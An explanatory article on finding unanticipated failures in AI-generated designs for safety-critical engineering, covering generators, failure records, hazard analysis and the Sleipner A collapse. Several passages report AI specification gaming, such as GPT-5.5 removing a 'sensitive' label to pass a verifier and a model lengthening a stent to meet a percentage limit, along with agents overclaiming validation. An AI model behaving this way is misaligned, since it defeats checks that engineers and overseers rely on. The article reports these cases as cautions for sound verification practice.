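# Detecting Unanticipated Failures in AI-Generated Designs for Safety-Critical Engineering

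## Generated designs, dangerous designs and the problem of unlisted failures

Generative AI for engineering is software that proposes designs, such as the shape of a bracket, the layout of a bridge, a circuit or a piece of control code. An engineer supplies a specification (loads, dimensions, materials, limits), and the software, called the generator, returns anywhere from one design to thousands. Most of them may be good. A dangerous design is one that could cause serious harm if someone built it and used it as intended. Engineers try to stop such designs with checks, which are automated rules, calculations, simulations or proofs that pass or reject a design. But people write checks for the failures they have thought of. An unanticipated failure is a type of failure that no existing check or test case covers, so a design that has one can pass every check.

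### From specification to design

Some generators are models trained on past designs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, built two such models for the tailgate of a Hyundai car. They described the tailgate with 13 numbers, such as the width of the back glass and the length of the gas lifter, and collected 189 versions that had failed in neither the drawing software nor a structural analysis.

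To train their diffusion model, a program adds random noise to the 13 numbers describing each of these tailgates, over as many as 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the original remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where x_t is the design after t steps, ε is the noise in it and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate a tailgate, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in 100 steps. The resulting 13 numbers are the new design.

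Flow matching is another way to turn noise into a design. The network learns a velocity, which specifies how to move each number at each moment. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk, 2026) uses a simple version in which a straight line joins a random point z to a real design x, so that x_t = (1 − t)z + tx and the velocity to learn is x − z. Many lines pass near any point, and the network learns their average velocity. To generate a design, the program follows the learned velocity from t = 0 to t = 1.

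The process described so far does not involve a specification. Lee and colleagues introduced their goals by steering the generation. They used a surrogate, a fast learned model that approximates a solver (software that computes physical behaviour from equations). The surrogate predicts the mass and displacement of each half-finished tailgate, and the program nudges the design towards lower values of both. The alternative is to make the specification an input from the start. *Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model that takes loads, supports and a material limit and returns a flat structural layout in about half a second, compared with about 69 seconds for a conventional optimiser at the same resolution.

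A generated design may be based on very little physics. Lee and colleagues had no surrogate for stress, so they searched without it and computed stress afterwards for the designs they selected. The flow model of de Campos and colleagues returns a design for any performance a user requests, even a combination of lift and drag that no wing section can have. Much of their paper is about detecting such cases. *Text2Structure3D* (2026) describes a diffusion model that produces bridge structures from a written description under a single dominant load, constant along the deck, which leaves out side wind, for example.

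The other main form of generator is an agent, a language model that writes geometry or code and works with engineering software. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a written brief and writes a program that draws the part. It runs the program to produce a 3D file and can request images from 21 viewpoints, including some x-ray views. A separate controller then runs a finite element analysis, which divides the part into many small pieces and computes how they stretch and bend. The controller reports which requirements failed and by how much, and the agent revises the program, for up to ten attempts.

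One of their briefs is for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. Its requirements include a maximum tube stress of 246.7 megapascals, a maximum frame movement of 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and no buckling below 1.5 times the rollover load. A frame passes if it meets every listed requirement, regardless of its other properties.

The wording of such a list matters too. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A stent shortens as it expands, and the redesign had to limit this shortening. In two of three early trials, the model made the whole stent longer, which reduces the shortening as a percentage without improving anything. The researchers then set the limit in millimetres instead of as a percentage.

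### What makes it safety-critical

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Aircraft, reactors and ventilators are examples. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. To reach that level, engineers try to list every harm the system could cause, then estimate the probability and severity of each. These estimates cover only the harms on the list, so they leave out unanticipated failures.

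Most of that report's concerns about AI involve AI inside a running machine, such as a car's vision system that misreads the road. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that engineers use to design one. An AI-generated bracket, for example, contains no AI, and any flaw is in the drawing before the part is made. Engineers can spend hours or weeks looking for that flaw, whereas a vision system has to be right within a fraction of a second. But if they miss it, every copy of the bracket will have the same flaw.

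One of the National Academies' concerns applies to both cases. A learned model is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, and such inputs are hard to recognize.

### Rare, unknown and merely unusual

Suppose a team is generating designs for a bracket that attaches to a jet engine with four bolts and carries a load through a pin in two lugs (projecting eyes). In one design out of 3,000, a reinforcing rib stops a fraction of a millimetre short of the plate it should brace. This is a rare failure of a known kind. The team has seen it before and checks every design for it, so its rarity hardly matters as long as the check works.

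Now suppose the rib is sound but passes so close to one bolt that a mechanic cannot get a spanner onto it. The bolt stays slack, vibration works it loose, and the bracket comes off. Nobody wrote a check for spanner clearance, and a stress analysis may not catch the problem either. *DeepJEB++* (Yoo, Jeong et al., 2026) generated thousands of brackets of this type and, as is common, fixed the bolts completely in its simulations, so they cannot show a bolt coming loose. This failure is of an unknown kind, but it need not be rare. It could affect one bracket in ten without the team knowing, because no check counts it.

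A third bracket has arms that branch like roots, and nothing in the company's archive resembles it. Full analysis and a load test show that it is stronger than the standard part, so the design is unusual but not dangerous.

"Rare" describes how often a failure occurs, "unknown" describes whether the team has a check for it, and "unusual" describes how a design compares with earlier ones. People confuse these terms, most often by assuming that a design that looks normal is safe. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues show a generated layout that looks almost the same as the optimal one but performs badly because the model put material slightly to one side of a support. A single solver run exposes this fault, which is easy to miss at a glance.

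Whether a failure is unknown to a team depends on what the team checks. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, asked to reproduce a jet-engine bracket from pictures, made a valid solid with the lugs and holes in place but incomplete fillets at the roots of the ribs. A fillet rounds an inner corner, where stress would otherwise concentrate. A team that checks only for a valid solid would pass this part, although the fault is known to teams that check fillets.

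A failure can be unanticipated even when the underlying problem is well known. Before a surgeon can use a stent, someone has to crimp it onto a balloon. Starostina and colleagues knew this, but they left crimping out of the agent's simulation because a full model took 17 to 39 hours per run, compared with about two hours without it. When they ran one of the agent's designs through the full model, its bends were less strained than the original's, as intended, but it needed about 16% more crimping force, and neighbouring tips touched at full crimp. They do not report that these effects make the stent dangerous. But no limit in the optimisation covered them, so a harmful side effect could have got through in the same way.

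### Why volume changes the problem

*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 275 papers on generative AI for software, computer hardware and chips. It finds that across these fields, generators are getting faster while evaluation remains slow, costly or incomplete. In hardware design, a single evaluation can take hours of simulation.

Mechanical parts can show the same gap. Heyrani Nobari's layouts take half a second each, so 10,000 of them take under an hour and a half. Stent simulations take two hours each, so 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years on one processor core, and the full model would need at least 19 years. The comparison is rough because a flat layout and a metal stent are very different problems. The language model cost about 19 dollars for the whole stent run. More processors would shorten the wait, but Starostina's team could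 rarely run even two simulations at once because it shared its software licences with colleagues.

Evaluation can be fast. In the same study, a simple elastic plate took less than a second to solve, and Yoo and colleagues ran more than 22,000 brackets through an automated analysis pipeline. Evaluation is still slow when it includes more difficult physics, such as permanent deformation, contact and damage, and a team that cuts back on this kind of evaluation can detect fewer kinds of failure.

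If one bracket design in 2,000 is dangerous, an engineer who draws 20 a year has about a 1% chance of drawing a dangerous one that year. At the same rate, a batch of 10,000 generated designs contains five dangerous ones on average. If the designs are independent, the chance that the batch contains none is (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 0.7%.

The company will build only one or two of the 10,000 brackets, and it will pick the lightest or the stiffest. That can make a dangerous choice more likely than the 1 in 2,000 chance of a random pick. A bracket may be the lightest precisely because it lacks material that would matter only under a load nobody listed.

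### A worked example, and two rates

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a generator to design brackets. It fully analyses a pilot batch of 4,000 designs and finds that 120 (3%) are faulty. The engineers sort these failures by cause into 12 classes, such as "part not connected to its support", and write checks for every class. Then they run the generator at scale and keep the next 10,000 designs that pass all the checks. Five of those are dangerous in ways that none of the 12 classes describes, and the team does not know that any dangerous designs remain.

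Chance alone could explain why the pilot missed these failures. A failure that affects one design in 10,000 has about a 67% chance of not appearing among 4,000 designs. The "full" analysis may also have left something out, as the stent simulation left out crimping. In that case, a larger pilot would not have helped.

The team now tries a method that flags suspicious designs. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous designs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe designs it flags. If it flags four of the five dangerous brackets and 100 of the 9,995 safe ones, the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 1%. Even at these rates, the engineers have 104 brackets to examine, and only one in 26 is dangerous. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, since a method that flags nothing would classify 99.95% of the batch correctly.

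Real filters can be much weaker. Yoo and colleagues used an AI model that describes images to screen pictures of generated brackets before turning them into 3D shapes. On 636 pictures that people had labelled, the filter let through 40.7% of the badly corrupt ones, a detection rate of about 59%, and rejected 14.0% of the good ones, its false alarm rate. (They call the 40.7% a false-positive rate because they use "positive" to mean "kept", whereas many papers use it to mean "flagged".) They intended the filter as a coarse first screen before geometric and solver checks, and a corrupt picture is not the same as a dangerous bracket. Still, the same rates in the invented batch would mean flagging about 1,400 safe brackets to catch three of the five dangerous ones.

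Yoo and colleagues could calculate both rates because people had already labelled the pictures. The bracket team has no labels for its five. It could try the method on the 120 faulty designs from the pilot, but that would give a detection rate only for the 12 old classes, and the method might do much worse on a kind of failure nobody has seen.

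## How often generated designs fail, and in what ways

The 120 faulty brackets from the pilot, sorted by cause into 12 failure classes, are the team's only evidence about how its generator fails. The first job is therefore to record each one with its specification, the check that caught it and the cause of the fault. Counts by class show which checks catch the most faults, and they can also be used to estimate failures that nobody has seen yet.

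Researchers have published failure records for generated designs of photonic chips, load-bearing parts, ship structures and flat structural layouts. The patterns of failure in these records are more useful to the team than the rates, because all the records come from benchmarks or research datasets, and products in use may fail at different rates.

### Invalid designs in photonics

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI agents on 26 tasks in photonics, the engineering of devices that guide light. The agents ran in 11 configurations, each a language model with the agent software around it. One task is to design part of a chip that sorts four wavelengths of light into four channels, using tiny rings with electric heaters. Sharper sorting can take more power, and heat from one ring can disturb the next. In the 16 open-ended tasks, the agents had to find their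 own design and were allowed two hours and up to 40 trial evaluations. In the other 10, they rebuilt a device from a published paper.

An automatic evaluator tests whether a design is valid. It checks that widths and gaps are large enough to manufacture, that the optical and electrical connections match the intended circuit, and that voltages, currents and temperatures stay within limits. The most demanding task has 51 such checks. A valid design then gets a performance score.

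Of the 176 open-ended designs, 70 (39.8%) were invalid, although another table in the same paper lists 107 valid designs, which would leave 69 invalid. All 110 rebuilt devices were valid. The rebuilt devices were simpler, single components with no heaters or wiring, so the experiment doesn't show whether the open-ended designs failed more often because agents had to invent them or because they were more complex.

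A design can also be valid but miss its performance targets. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design on all 16 open-ended tasks, but only 2 of those designs met the targets, even with a 5% tolerance.

The faults varied a lot between models. In the table below, "geometry" covers manufacturing rules and optical connections, "electrical" covers faults such as short circuits, and "physical limits" covers problems such as excessive heat or loss of light. A design can appear under more than one heading.

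| Model | Main faults in its 16 final designs | Designs that met the targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | none | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | physical limits in 1 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | physical limits in 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | physical limits in 7 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder | geometry in 7, electrical in 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | geometry in 8, electrical in 5 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (high setting) | geometry in 14 | 1 |

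A team that had studied only GLM's failures would focus on geometry checks. If it then switched to Gemini, most of the failures would be of other kinds. A failure record applies only to the model that produced the designs, so a team that changes models has to start a new record.

GPT-6 Astra's final designs were valid partly because the agent could use the evaluator's feedback to fix faults. During these tasks, the evaluator returned fault messages or warnings on 148 trial designs, and the agent dealt with the serious ones before it submitted anything. A team should therefore log the faults in intermediate designs too, since they show what the generator tends to get wrong before anything corrects it.

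One submission, for an optical switch with four ports, passed the manufacturing rules even though two of its heaters each touched three separate metal circuits. A separate check on connections caught the fault and kept the design from going further. The evaluator likewise caught every failure in the 39.8% because somebody had written a check for it. These chips are not safety-critical, and the figure does not measure faults that the benchmark's designers did not think of.

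Momeni and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check the logs of 89 runs for 14 kinds of mistake. It found inadequate validation, where an agent claims more than its tests support, in half of the Gemini 4 Argon design runs it read. In one of them, the agent calibrated its heaters in isolation and called the result exact, although the evaluator models all thirty heat sources together, including the heat that leaks between them. In a GLM run, the agent found a sign error in its settings, worked out the correction, and then kept using the old settings.

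Nobody compared these verdicts with those of human reviewers, and the samples are small (14 design runs for Gemini, 8 for Opus 5.5). The reviews also don't closely match the evaluator's results. The reviewing model found a broken instruction or constraint in 75% of the Opus runs, yet the evaluator rated 15 of Opus's 16 designs valid. Still, the heater example is a good reason not to accept an agent's statement that it has validated a design. The team needs to see which tests the agent ran and what those tests left out.

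### Parts that stick out or come in pieces

Mechanical parts fail in more familiar ways. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (May 2026), Berger, Usama and colleagues had language models design aluminium parts from a load case, which specifies the supports, the forces and the region the part must stay inside. One agent plans the part, another writes the code to draw it, and two more review the geometry and the solver's stress results. The researchers wrote 20 load cases and varied the size and force to make 500 versions. They used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

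The most common failures were parts that extended outside the design space and parts in disconnected pieces. Berger and colleagues attribute both to the models' weak spatial reasoning. Occasionally a part had no material where a load or support was supposed to act. Solver failures were relatively rare. The distribution of failures was similar for all four models, unlike in photonics.

The share of designs that broke the limits of the design space was 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The violations also varied in size. For Gemini 3 Pro, the volume outside the limits averaged 12.7% of the design space, with a standard deviation of 46.1%. Because a volume can't be negative, a spread that wide means that most parts stuck out a little or not at all and a few stuck out very far.

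The success rate at a single stage can overstate how many designs get through all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's drawing code ran without a geometric error 97.5% of the time. Software could then divide the part into small elements for analysis (meshing) 76.3% of the time, and the solver succeeded 86.8% of the time. The solver can't succeed on more parts than the mesher does, so the last figure presumably counts only parts that reached the solver. If each rate counts only attempts that passed the previous stage, about 65% of attempts (0.975 × 0.763 × 0.868) got through all three, and the rest produced no stress result.

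In the stress results, one model's average hid designs that were weaker than the target. The safety factor is the material's yield strength (the stress at which it deforms permanently) divided by the highest stress in the part, and the target was between 2 and 5. When the agents received the solver's results, 49 of 83 designs landed in that range, compared with 6 of 27 when they did not. Most of the others were too strong, which wastes metal but is not dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, with a quarter of its designs below 2 whether or not it received the solver's feedback. Its average safety factor in the main experiment was still 4.96, close to the top of the range. The samples are small, so I would not read much into the exact fraction.

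### A better average with a worse tail

In *MiDShip* (October 2026), Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues generated cargo-hold structures for ships, each described by 120 numbers. They tested every structure against 25 requirements from the American Bureau of Shipping's rules, such as minimum plate thicknesses. Of 6,020 random designs, none met all 25 requirements, and the average design violated 13.2 of them.

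The researchers then tried two ways of producing better designs. The first was a repair program that took roughly the better half of the random designs and changed the dimensions responsible for each rule violation. They wrote this program as ordinary code with a language model's help, so its errors are not those of a generative model. The second was a search that started from the 25 best random designs and used a neural network's predictions to move towards designs with fewer violations.

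| Rules broken | Repaired designs | Searched designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,952 (79.4%) | 322 (64.9%) |
| 1 | 914 (14.7%) | 145 (29.2%) |
| 2 | 206 (3.3%) | 29 (5.8%) |
| 3 | 142 (2.3%) | 0 |
| 4 | 23 (0.4%) | 0 |
| Total | 6,237 | 496 |
| Mean | 0.296 | 0.409 |

Repaired designs broke an average of only 0.296 rules, fewer than searched designs, but their worst failures were more severe. Among the repaired designs, 165 broke three or four rules, including 23 that broke four, while no searched design broke more than two. The smaller number of searched designs doesn't explain this, since about 13 of the 496 would have broken three or more at the repair program's rate. The comparison was not fair, because the search had much better starting points, but the ranking of the two methods depends on whether they are judged by the mean or the worst case.

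Three of the 25 rules account for 86% of the remaining violations, and Bagazinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to a single step. After each repair, the drawing program moved the stiffeners (the bars that brace a plate) to line up with neighbouring parts, which changed the spacing used in the repair calculations. One cause like this can break several rules in the same ship, and counting by rule would make it look like several problems, so a failure class should group failures by cause.

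Even the full table does not show how badly a design breaks a rule. One plate at half its required thickness could be worse than four plates that are each slightly too thin. The dataset stores the gap between the required and actual value for every rule, which can serve as a severity score, a measure of how close a design is to a given failure or how far past it. The dataset does not cover buckling, fatigue or the loads on a whole ship. The table also omits another 17 repaired designs because the drawing program could not build them, a tiny share of the total but nearly as many as the 23 worst designs.

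### Floating material, mean and median

Topology optimisation means arranging material within a space so that it carries a load well. A conventional program divides the space into small squares and adjusts the material in each one over many rounds of analysis. It usually aims to minimise compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under load, for a fixed amount of material. Generators that learn from finished layouts skip most of that work, but they sometimes produce floating material, which is not attached to the rest of the structure. A floating piece may be small and harmless, or half of a strut that was supposed to carry the load.

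Mazé and Ahmed (2022), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, pointed out that earlier generators learned to copy reference layouts pixel by pixel. A few wrong pixels can ruin a layout's performance, as in the earlier example of material placed beside a support. Their generator, TopoDiff, used two extra neural networks to steer it away from high compliance and floating material. Giannone and Ahmed (2023), in *Diffusing the Optimal Topology*, noted that learned generators could still produce floating material under unfamiliar loads and supports. They cleaned up the layouts with 5 to 10 final rounds of conventional optimisation.

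*Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei, August 2025) compared a newer diffusion model with TopoDiff and with TopologyGAN, an older generator of a different type. The errors below are differences in compliance between generated and conventionally optimised layouts.

| Generator | Mean error | Median error | Designs with error above 30% | Designs with floating material |
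|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopologyGAN | 48.5% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 46.8% |
| TopoDiff (steered) | 4.4% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Lutheran and colleagues | 2.7%, without high-error designs | 0.5% | 6.2% | 7.4% |

TopologyGAN's median compliance error was 2.1%, but its mean error was 48.5%. For the mean to be that high, the worst tenth of the layouts must have had an average error above 200%, or roughly three times the reference compliance, even if every other layout had an error of 30%. The median describes a typical design, which is rarely the one that hurts somebody, and it would stay the same even if every layout in the worse half collapsed.

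The newest model has the lowest mean error in the table, 2.7%, but Lutheran and colleagues left high-error designs out of that mean. They report that these were 6.2% of the total. If they cut at 30%, the threshold they use elsewhere, and every excluded design had an error of exactly 30%, the full mean would be 0.938 × 2.7 + 0.062 × 30, or about 4.4%, the same as TopoDiff's. With that cutoff, the true mean would be higher, because the excluded errors would all be above 30%. Their model makes better typical layouts than TopoDiff but also more than twice as many bad ones.

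The test behind the floating-material column counts connected regions, so a design with one stray pixel counts as one failure, the same as a design with a severed strut.

The table doesn't include layouts that break the boundary conditions, for example by failing to connect to a fixed support. In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025), a person inspected three TopoDiff layouts for each of 100 combinations of loads and supports, and judged that 48.3% of the layouts had this fault. By comparison, about one in twenty of TopoDiff's layouts had floating material. TopoDiff's steering networks target compliance and floating material, and have no separate test for broken boundary conditions.

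That number may overstate the danger. The inspector checked by eye, without running a solver to measure how much each fault mattered, and an efficient structure does not always need every available support. Still, this is the clearest case in these records of a common failure that the standard statistics missed.

Kim and colleagues then trained small classifiers on human labels and used them to steer the generator. Boundary faults fell to 31.3% after one round of labelling and 28.7% after a second. Floating material rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round, then fell to 4.7% after the second. Fixing one class of failure can make another more common, at least temporarily, so a team has to recount every class after each change.

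### How to report failures

The bracket team should report the number of designs in each failure class and the spread of severity scores within each class, not just that "3% of designs were faulty." It can add the mean and median as extras. It should also identify the worst designs individually and keep their files so that an engineer can see what went wrong.

Failure rates should be calculated from every attempt, including designs that crashed the CAD program, the mesher or the solver. Momeni and colleagues give invalid designs a score of zero, which is much better than dropping them but doesn't show what went wrong. A safety report should list crashes as a separate class, because nobody knows whether those designs were dangerous. When checks run in stages, the report should give the denominator with each percentage.

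The team should also run the generator more than once on the same specifications. In the photonics benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted all 26 tasks three times. Its average score varied little between runs (0.316, with a standard deviation of 0.011), and it produced 11, 12 and 12 valid designs on the open-ended tasks. However, the second and third runs did not fail on exactly the same tasks. A design for sorting eight wavelengths was valid in the first two runs and invalid in the third, while one of the optical filters was invalid in the first two and valid in the third. Three other tasks failed every time. Most of the other configurations had only one run per task, so small differences between models in that benchmark may be due to chance.

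Failure rates also depend on the conditions of each run. When the researchers gave GLM 5.3 Flash, on its maximum setting, four hours instead of two and 60 trial evaluations instead of 40, the number of valid designs rose from three to six out of 16. A failure rate should therefore be reported with the model version, agent software, time limit and number of attempts, so that other teams don't compare it with results from different conditions.

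Finally, the report should list failure classes that turned up only once separately instead of grouping them under "other". A single odd failure among 4,000 brackets suggests there may be more kinds that the pilot missed.

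## Writing the checks every design must pass, and testing those checks

The bracket team wrote its 12 checks after seeing 12 kinds of failure. To write checks before a failure occurs, engineers use hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm.

### Listing the hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system one component at a time and write down how each could fail, why, and what would happen next. One entry for the bracket might be that repeated loading starts a crack at the pin hole, the lug splits and the pin tears free. They then rate each failure's severity, its probability and how hard it is to detect, for example from 1 to 5, and multiply the ratings to get a priority number from 1 to 125.

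That number is a crude guide. A failure that would kill people but is very unlikely and easy to detect scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a nuisance rated 2 on every scale scores 8. A team that wrote checks only for high-scoring failures could leave the fatal one unchecked.

An FMEA of the bracket would probably include "bolt works loose". It might not get as far as the mechanic who could not fit a spanner onto the bolt, because no component has failed at that point. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to this kind of problem because it starts from control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical guidance for using it on real projects, and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

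1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe. An action can be missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the 2024 version of *STPA Introduction*, Thomas gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes while landing, although none of its parts has broken. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration triggers the touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thruster in mid-air.

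For the bracket, the controller is the mechanic and the control action is tightening four bolts to a set torque. The unsafe action is leaving a bolt slack. That could happen because there is no room for the spanner, or because the torque wrench jams against a rib and clicks early, so the mechanic believes the bolt is tight. The second scenario has the same structure as the lander crash, and an engineer thinking only about the metal would be unlikely to think of it.

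Comparisons of FMEA and STPA differ on how much STPA adds. A team led by Sulaman applied both to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Teikari reviewed hazard analysis for nuclear control systems and reported that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that older methods had missed. For a generated part, it makes sense to use FMEA for the part itself and STPA for the people and machines around it.

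### From a hazard to a check

Before a program can test a requirement like "the mechanic can reach the bolts", someone has to restate it as a measurable condition, such as that a cylinder of a given size above each bolt hole is free of material. The table does this for five bracket hazards, with invented limits.

| Hazard | Requirement | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| A rib does not reach the plate | Every rib shares a face with the plate | Geometry |
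| The mechanic can't tighten a bolt | A cylinder 40 mm wide and 80 mm tall above each bolt hole is empty | Geometry |
| A lug tears at the pin | The metal around the pin hole has the thickness that the design code requires | Design code |
| The bracket bends permanently | Under every listed load, the highest stress stays below two-thirds of the yield strength | Coarse simulation |
| Vibration loosens a bolt | Every bolt keeps 70% of its clamping force through the listed vibration | Fine simulation with contact |

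The checks go from fastest to slowest. Geometry and design-code checks can take seconds, a coarse simulation perhaps minutes, and a fine one hours. Proof comes last and applies mostly to software, so it would matter here only if the bracket carried something with a controller.

If a design has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects the computing time but not which designs pass. Running the quick checks first saves more simulations when more designs are faulty. About 3% of the team's designs are faulty, so the team has to generate roughly 10,300 to keep 10,000, and the quick checks can save at most about 300 fine simulations. In the tests by Berger and colleagues, the worst model's parts usually stuck out of the design space, and checking geometry first would have saved six out of every seven simulations.

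With so few rejections, the bracket team will be tempted to save money another way, by running the fine simulation only on brackets that look doubtful in the coarse one. That does affect which designs pass, because a weak bracket that looks strong in the coarse simulation will never reach the one that could reveal its weakness. The team should therefore also run the fine simulation on a random sample of the brackets that look strong.

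Running the checks in order also leaves gaps in the failure record. A bracket that fails on geometry never gets a stress analysis, so any stress fault it has goes uncounted. In a pilot batch, it is worth running every check a design can physically undergo, even after it fails one.

### The test-oracle problem

Every check compares a result with a right answer, and software testers call the source of that answer an oracle. The test-oracle problem is that a good oracle is often missing. The design code is the oracle for a lug's thickness. But if the solver calculates that a bracket with a new shape moves 0.8 mm under load, no table gives the correct movement to compare that with.

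Engineers get around this with partial oracles. They can compare the results of two solvers, measure a real part under load, or test relations that any correct answer must satisfy. In a linear analysis, for example, doubling the load doubles the movement, and the forces at the four bolts must balance the load on the pin. A wrong answer can satisfy both relations. If someone enters half the correct stiffness for the metal, every movement comes out twice as large as it should be, but doubling the load still doubles the movement and the forces still balance.

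A check can also easily test something close to the outcome instead of the outcome itself. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare platform that AI agents wrote for an operator with no training in software engineering. Several of the platform's monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but did not establish that a usable backup existed.

### Verified, but not what anyone wanted

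Even with a perfect oracle, a check can pass the wrong design if the requirement leaves out part of what people wanted. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) describes Foundry, a tool in which the language model GPT-5.5 writes the rules that connect ready-made software components. A verifier then searches for a sequence of actions that breaks a stated safety rule. If it finds one, the model gets the sequence and tries again.

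One of Cunha's applications has a queue for messages that the system failed to process. People often copy such queues to less protected storage, so the safety rule was that no message in the queue may have the label "sensitive". In two of three runs, GPT-5.5 satisfied this rule by removing the label. The verifier correctly passed the design because no message in the queue had the label, but the sensitive data could still be there. In the third run, the model prohibited adding the label to messages already in the queue, which also leaves the sensitive data there.

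A bracket generator could exploit the spanner requirement in the same way. A bracket with only three bolt holes would meet the requirement, because there is an empty cylinder above every hole. Generators can be good at finding such gaps, so the team would also need to require four holes in the listed positions.

Cunha addressed this by adding scenarios, which are short sequences of actions that the user marks as allowed or forbidden. The verifier can test scenarios but not written instructions. Cunha tried this on 12 variants of three applications, with three runs each. A minimal set of scenarios led to the intended design in every run for 10 variants, while a written prompt did so for 8. After one revision, the scenarios worked for all 12 variants and the prompts for 11.

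Those scenarios came from someone who already knew the intended design. When the language model proposed the scenarios and the user only classified them, 10 scenarios were enough for 5 of the 12 variants and 20 were enough for 9. Missing scenarios were the main cause of failure, in 26 of the 72 runs. In one application, the model never proposed a scenario in which someone shared a file before decrypting it. In other runs, its rules fit the scenarios too closely. Given an example with two failed messages, it wrote a rule that worked only when there were exactly two.

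"Verified" also had a narrow meaning here, because the verifier considered at most three items of each type and sequences of up to 10 steps. For one variant, allowing four items instead of three increased checking time from 35 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Still, Cunha attributed most failures to incomplete specifications, not to these limits. Scenarios improve a specification by adding to it, and somebody has to think of each addition.

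### When the solver is wrong: Sleipner A

Many engineering checks use a solver as their oracle, so an error in the solver can affect every design. The loss of the Sleipner A platform base shows how such an error can get past many checks.

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the platform's concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for attaching the deck. The base was 110 m high and made up of 24 hollow cells. Small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to resist its pressure. One of these walls broke. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*. The total loss was about 700 million dollars.

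The owner, Statoil, investigated. The designers' finite element model divided the structure into 23,000 elements, and in the area that failed, the calculated shear forces (which tend to slide one part of a wall past the next) were only 53% of the correct values, according to *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). SINTEF, the investigation's technical adviser, also blamed poor anchorage of the reinforcing steel. Norwegian Contractors ran its own investigation, and its tests of eight full-scale sections confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

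The formula for the wall's strength was wrong as well. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, give these figures, in metres of water above the wall:

| | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Failure predicted by the design code's formula | 120 m |
| Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Greatest depth planned, while attaching the deck | 70 m |
| Actual failure | about 65 m |
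| Failure predicted by a better analysis afterwards | 62 m |

The last row also comes from finite element analysis, and the result is good. The method could have predicted the failure if the designers had modelled the wall properly.

The designers' software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases, then listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. But it underestimated the load at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it left those places off the list. The manual check, meant as a safeguard, therefore covered only the locations that the faulty calculation had flagged. The bracket team would run the same risk if it used a coarse simulation to choose which brackets to examine closely.

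Correcting the forces would not have been enough. Statoil's investigators concluded that the joint needed its own detailed analysis, which nobody had done. Collins and colleagues found that the wall could have resisted about 20 m more water if the steel links through it had continued further up, or if certain bars had been half a metre longer. That would have been enough for the planned 70 m but well short of 105 m.

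A short calculation could have exposed the error in the forces. Water pressure p on a straight wall of length L produces a shear force of about pL/2 per metre of height at each end, because the two ends share the load. At a depth of 65 m, the pressure is about 650 kilopascals. For a wall 4 m long (a length chosen for illustration), that gives 1,300 kilonewtons per metre, so an engineer should immediately question a computer result of 690. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016) uses the Sleipner mistakes as an exercise in this kind of checking.

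Collins and colleagues recommend always doing such calculations, however sophisticated the software. The engineers of the replacement base went further and designed all of it by hand, because correcting the software would have taken too long. Most of the structure had been built by the time the new computer results arrived.

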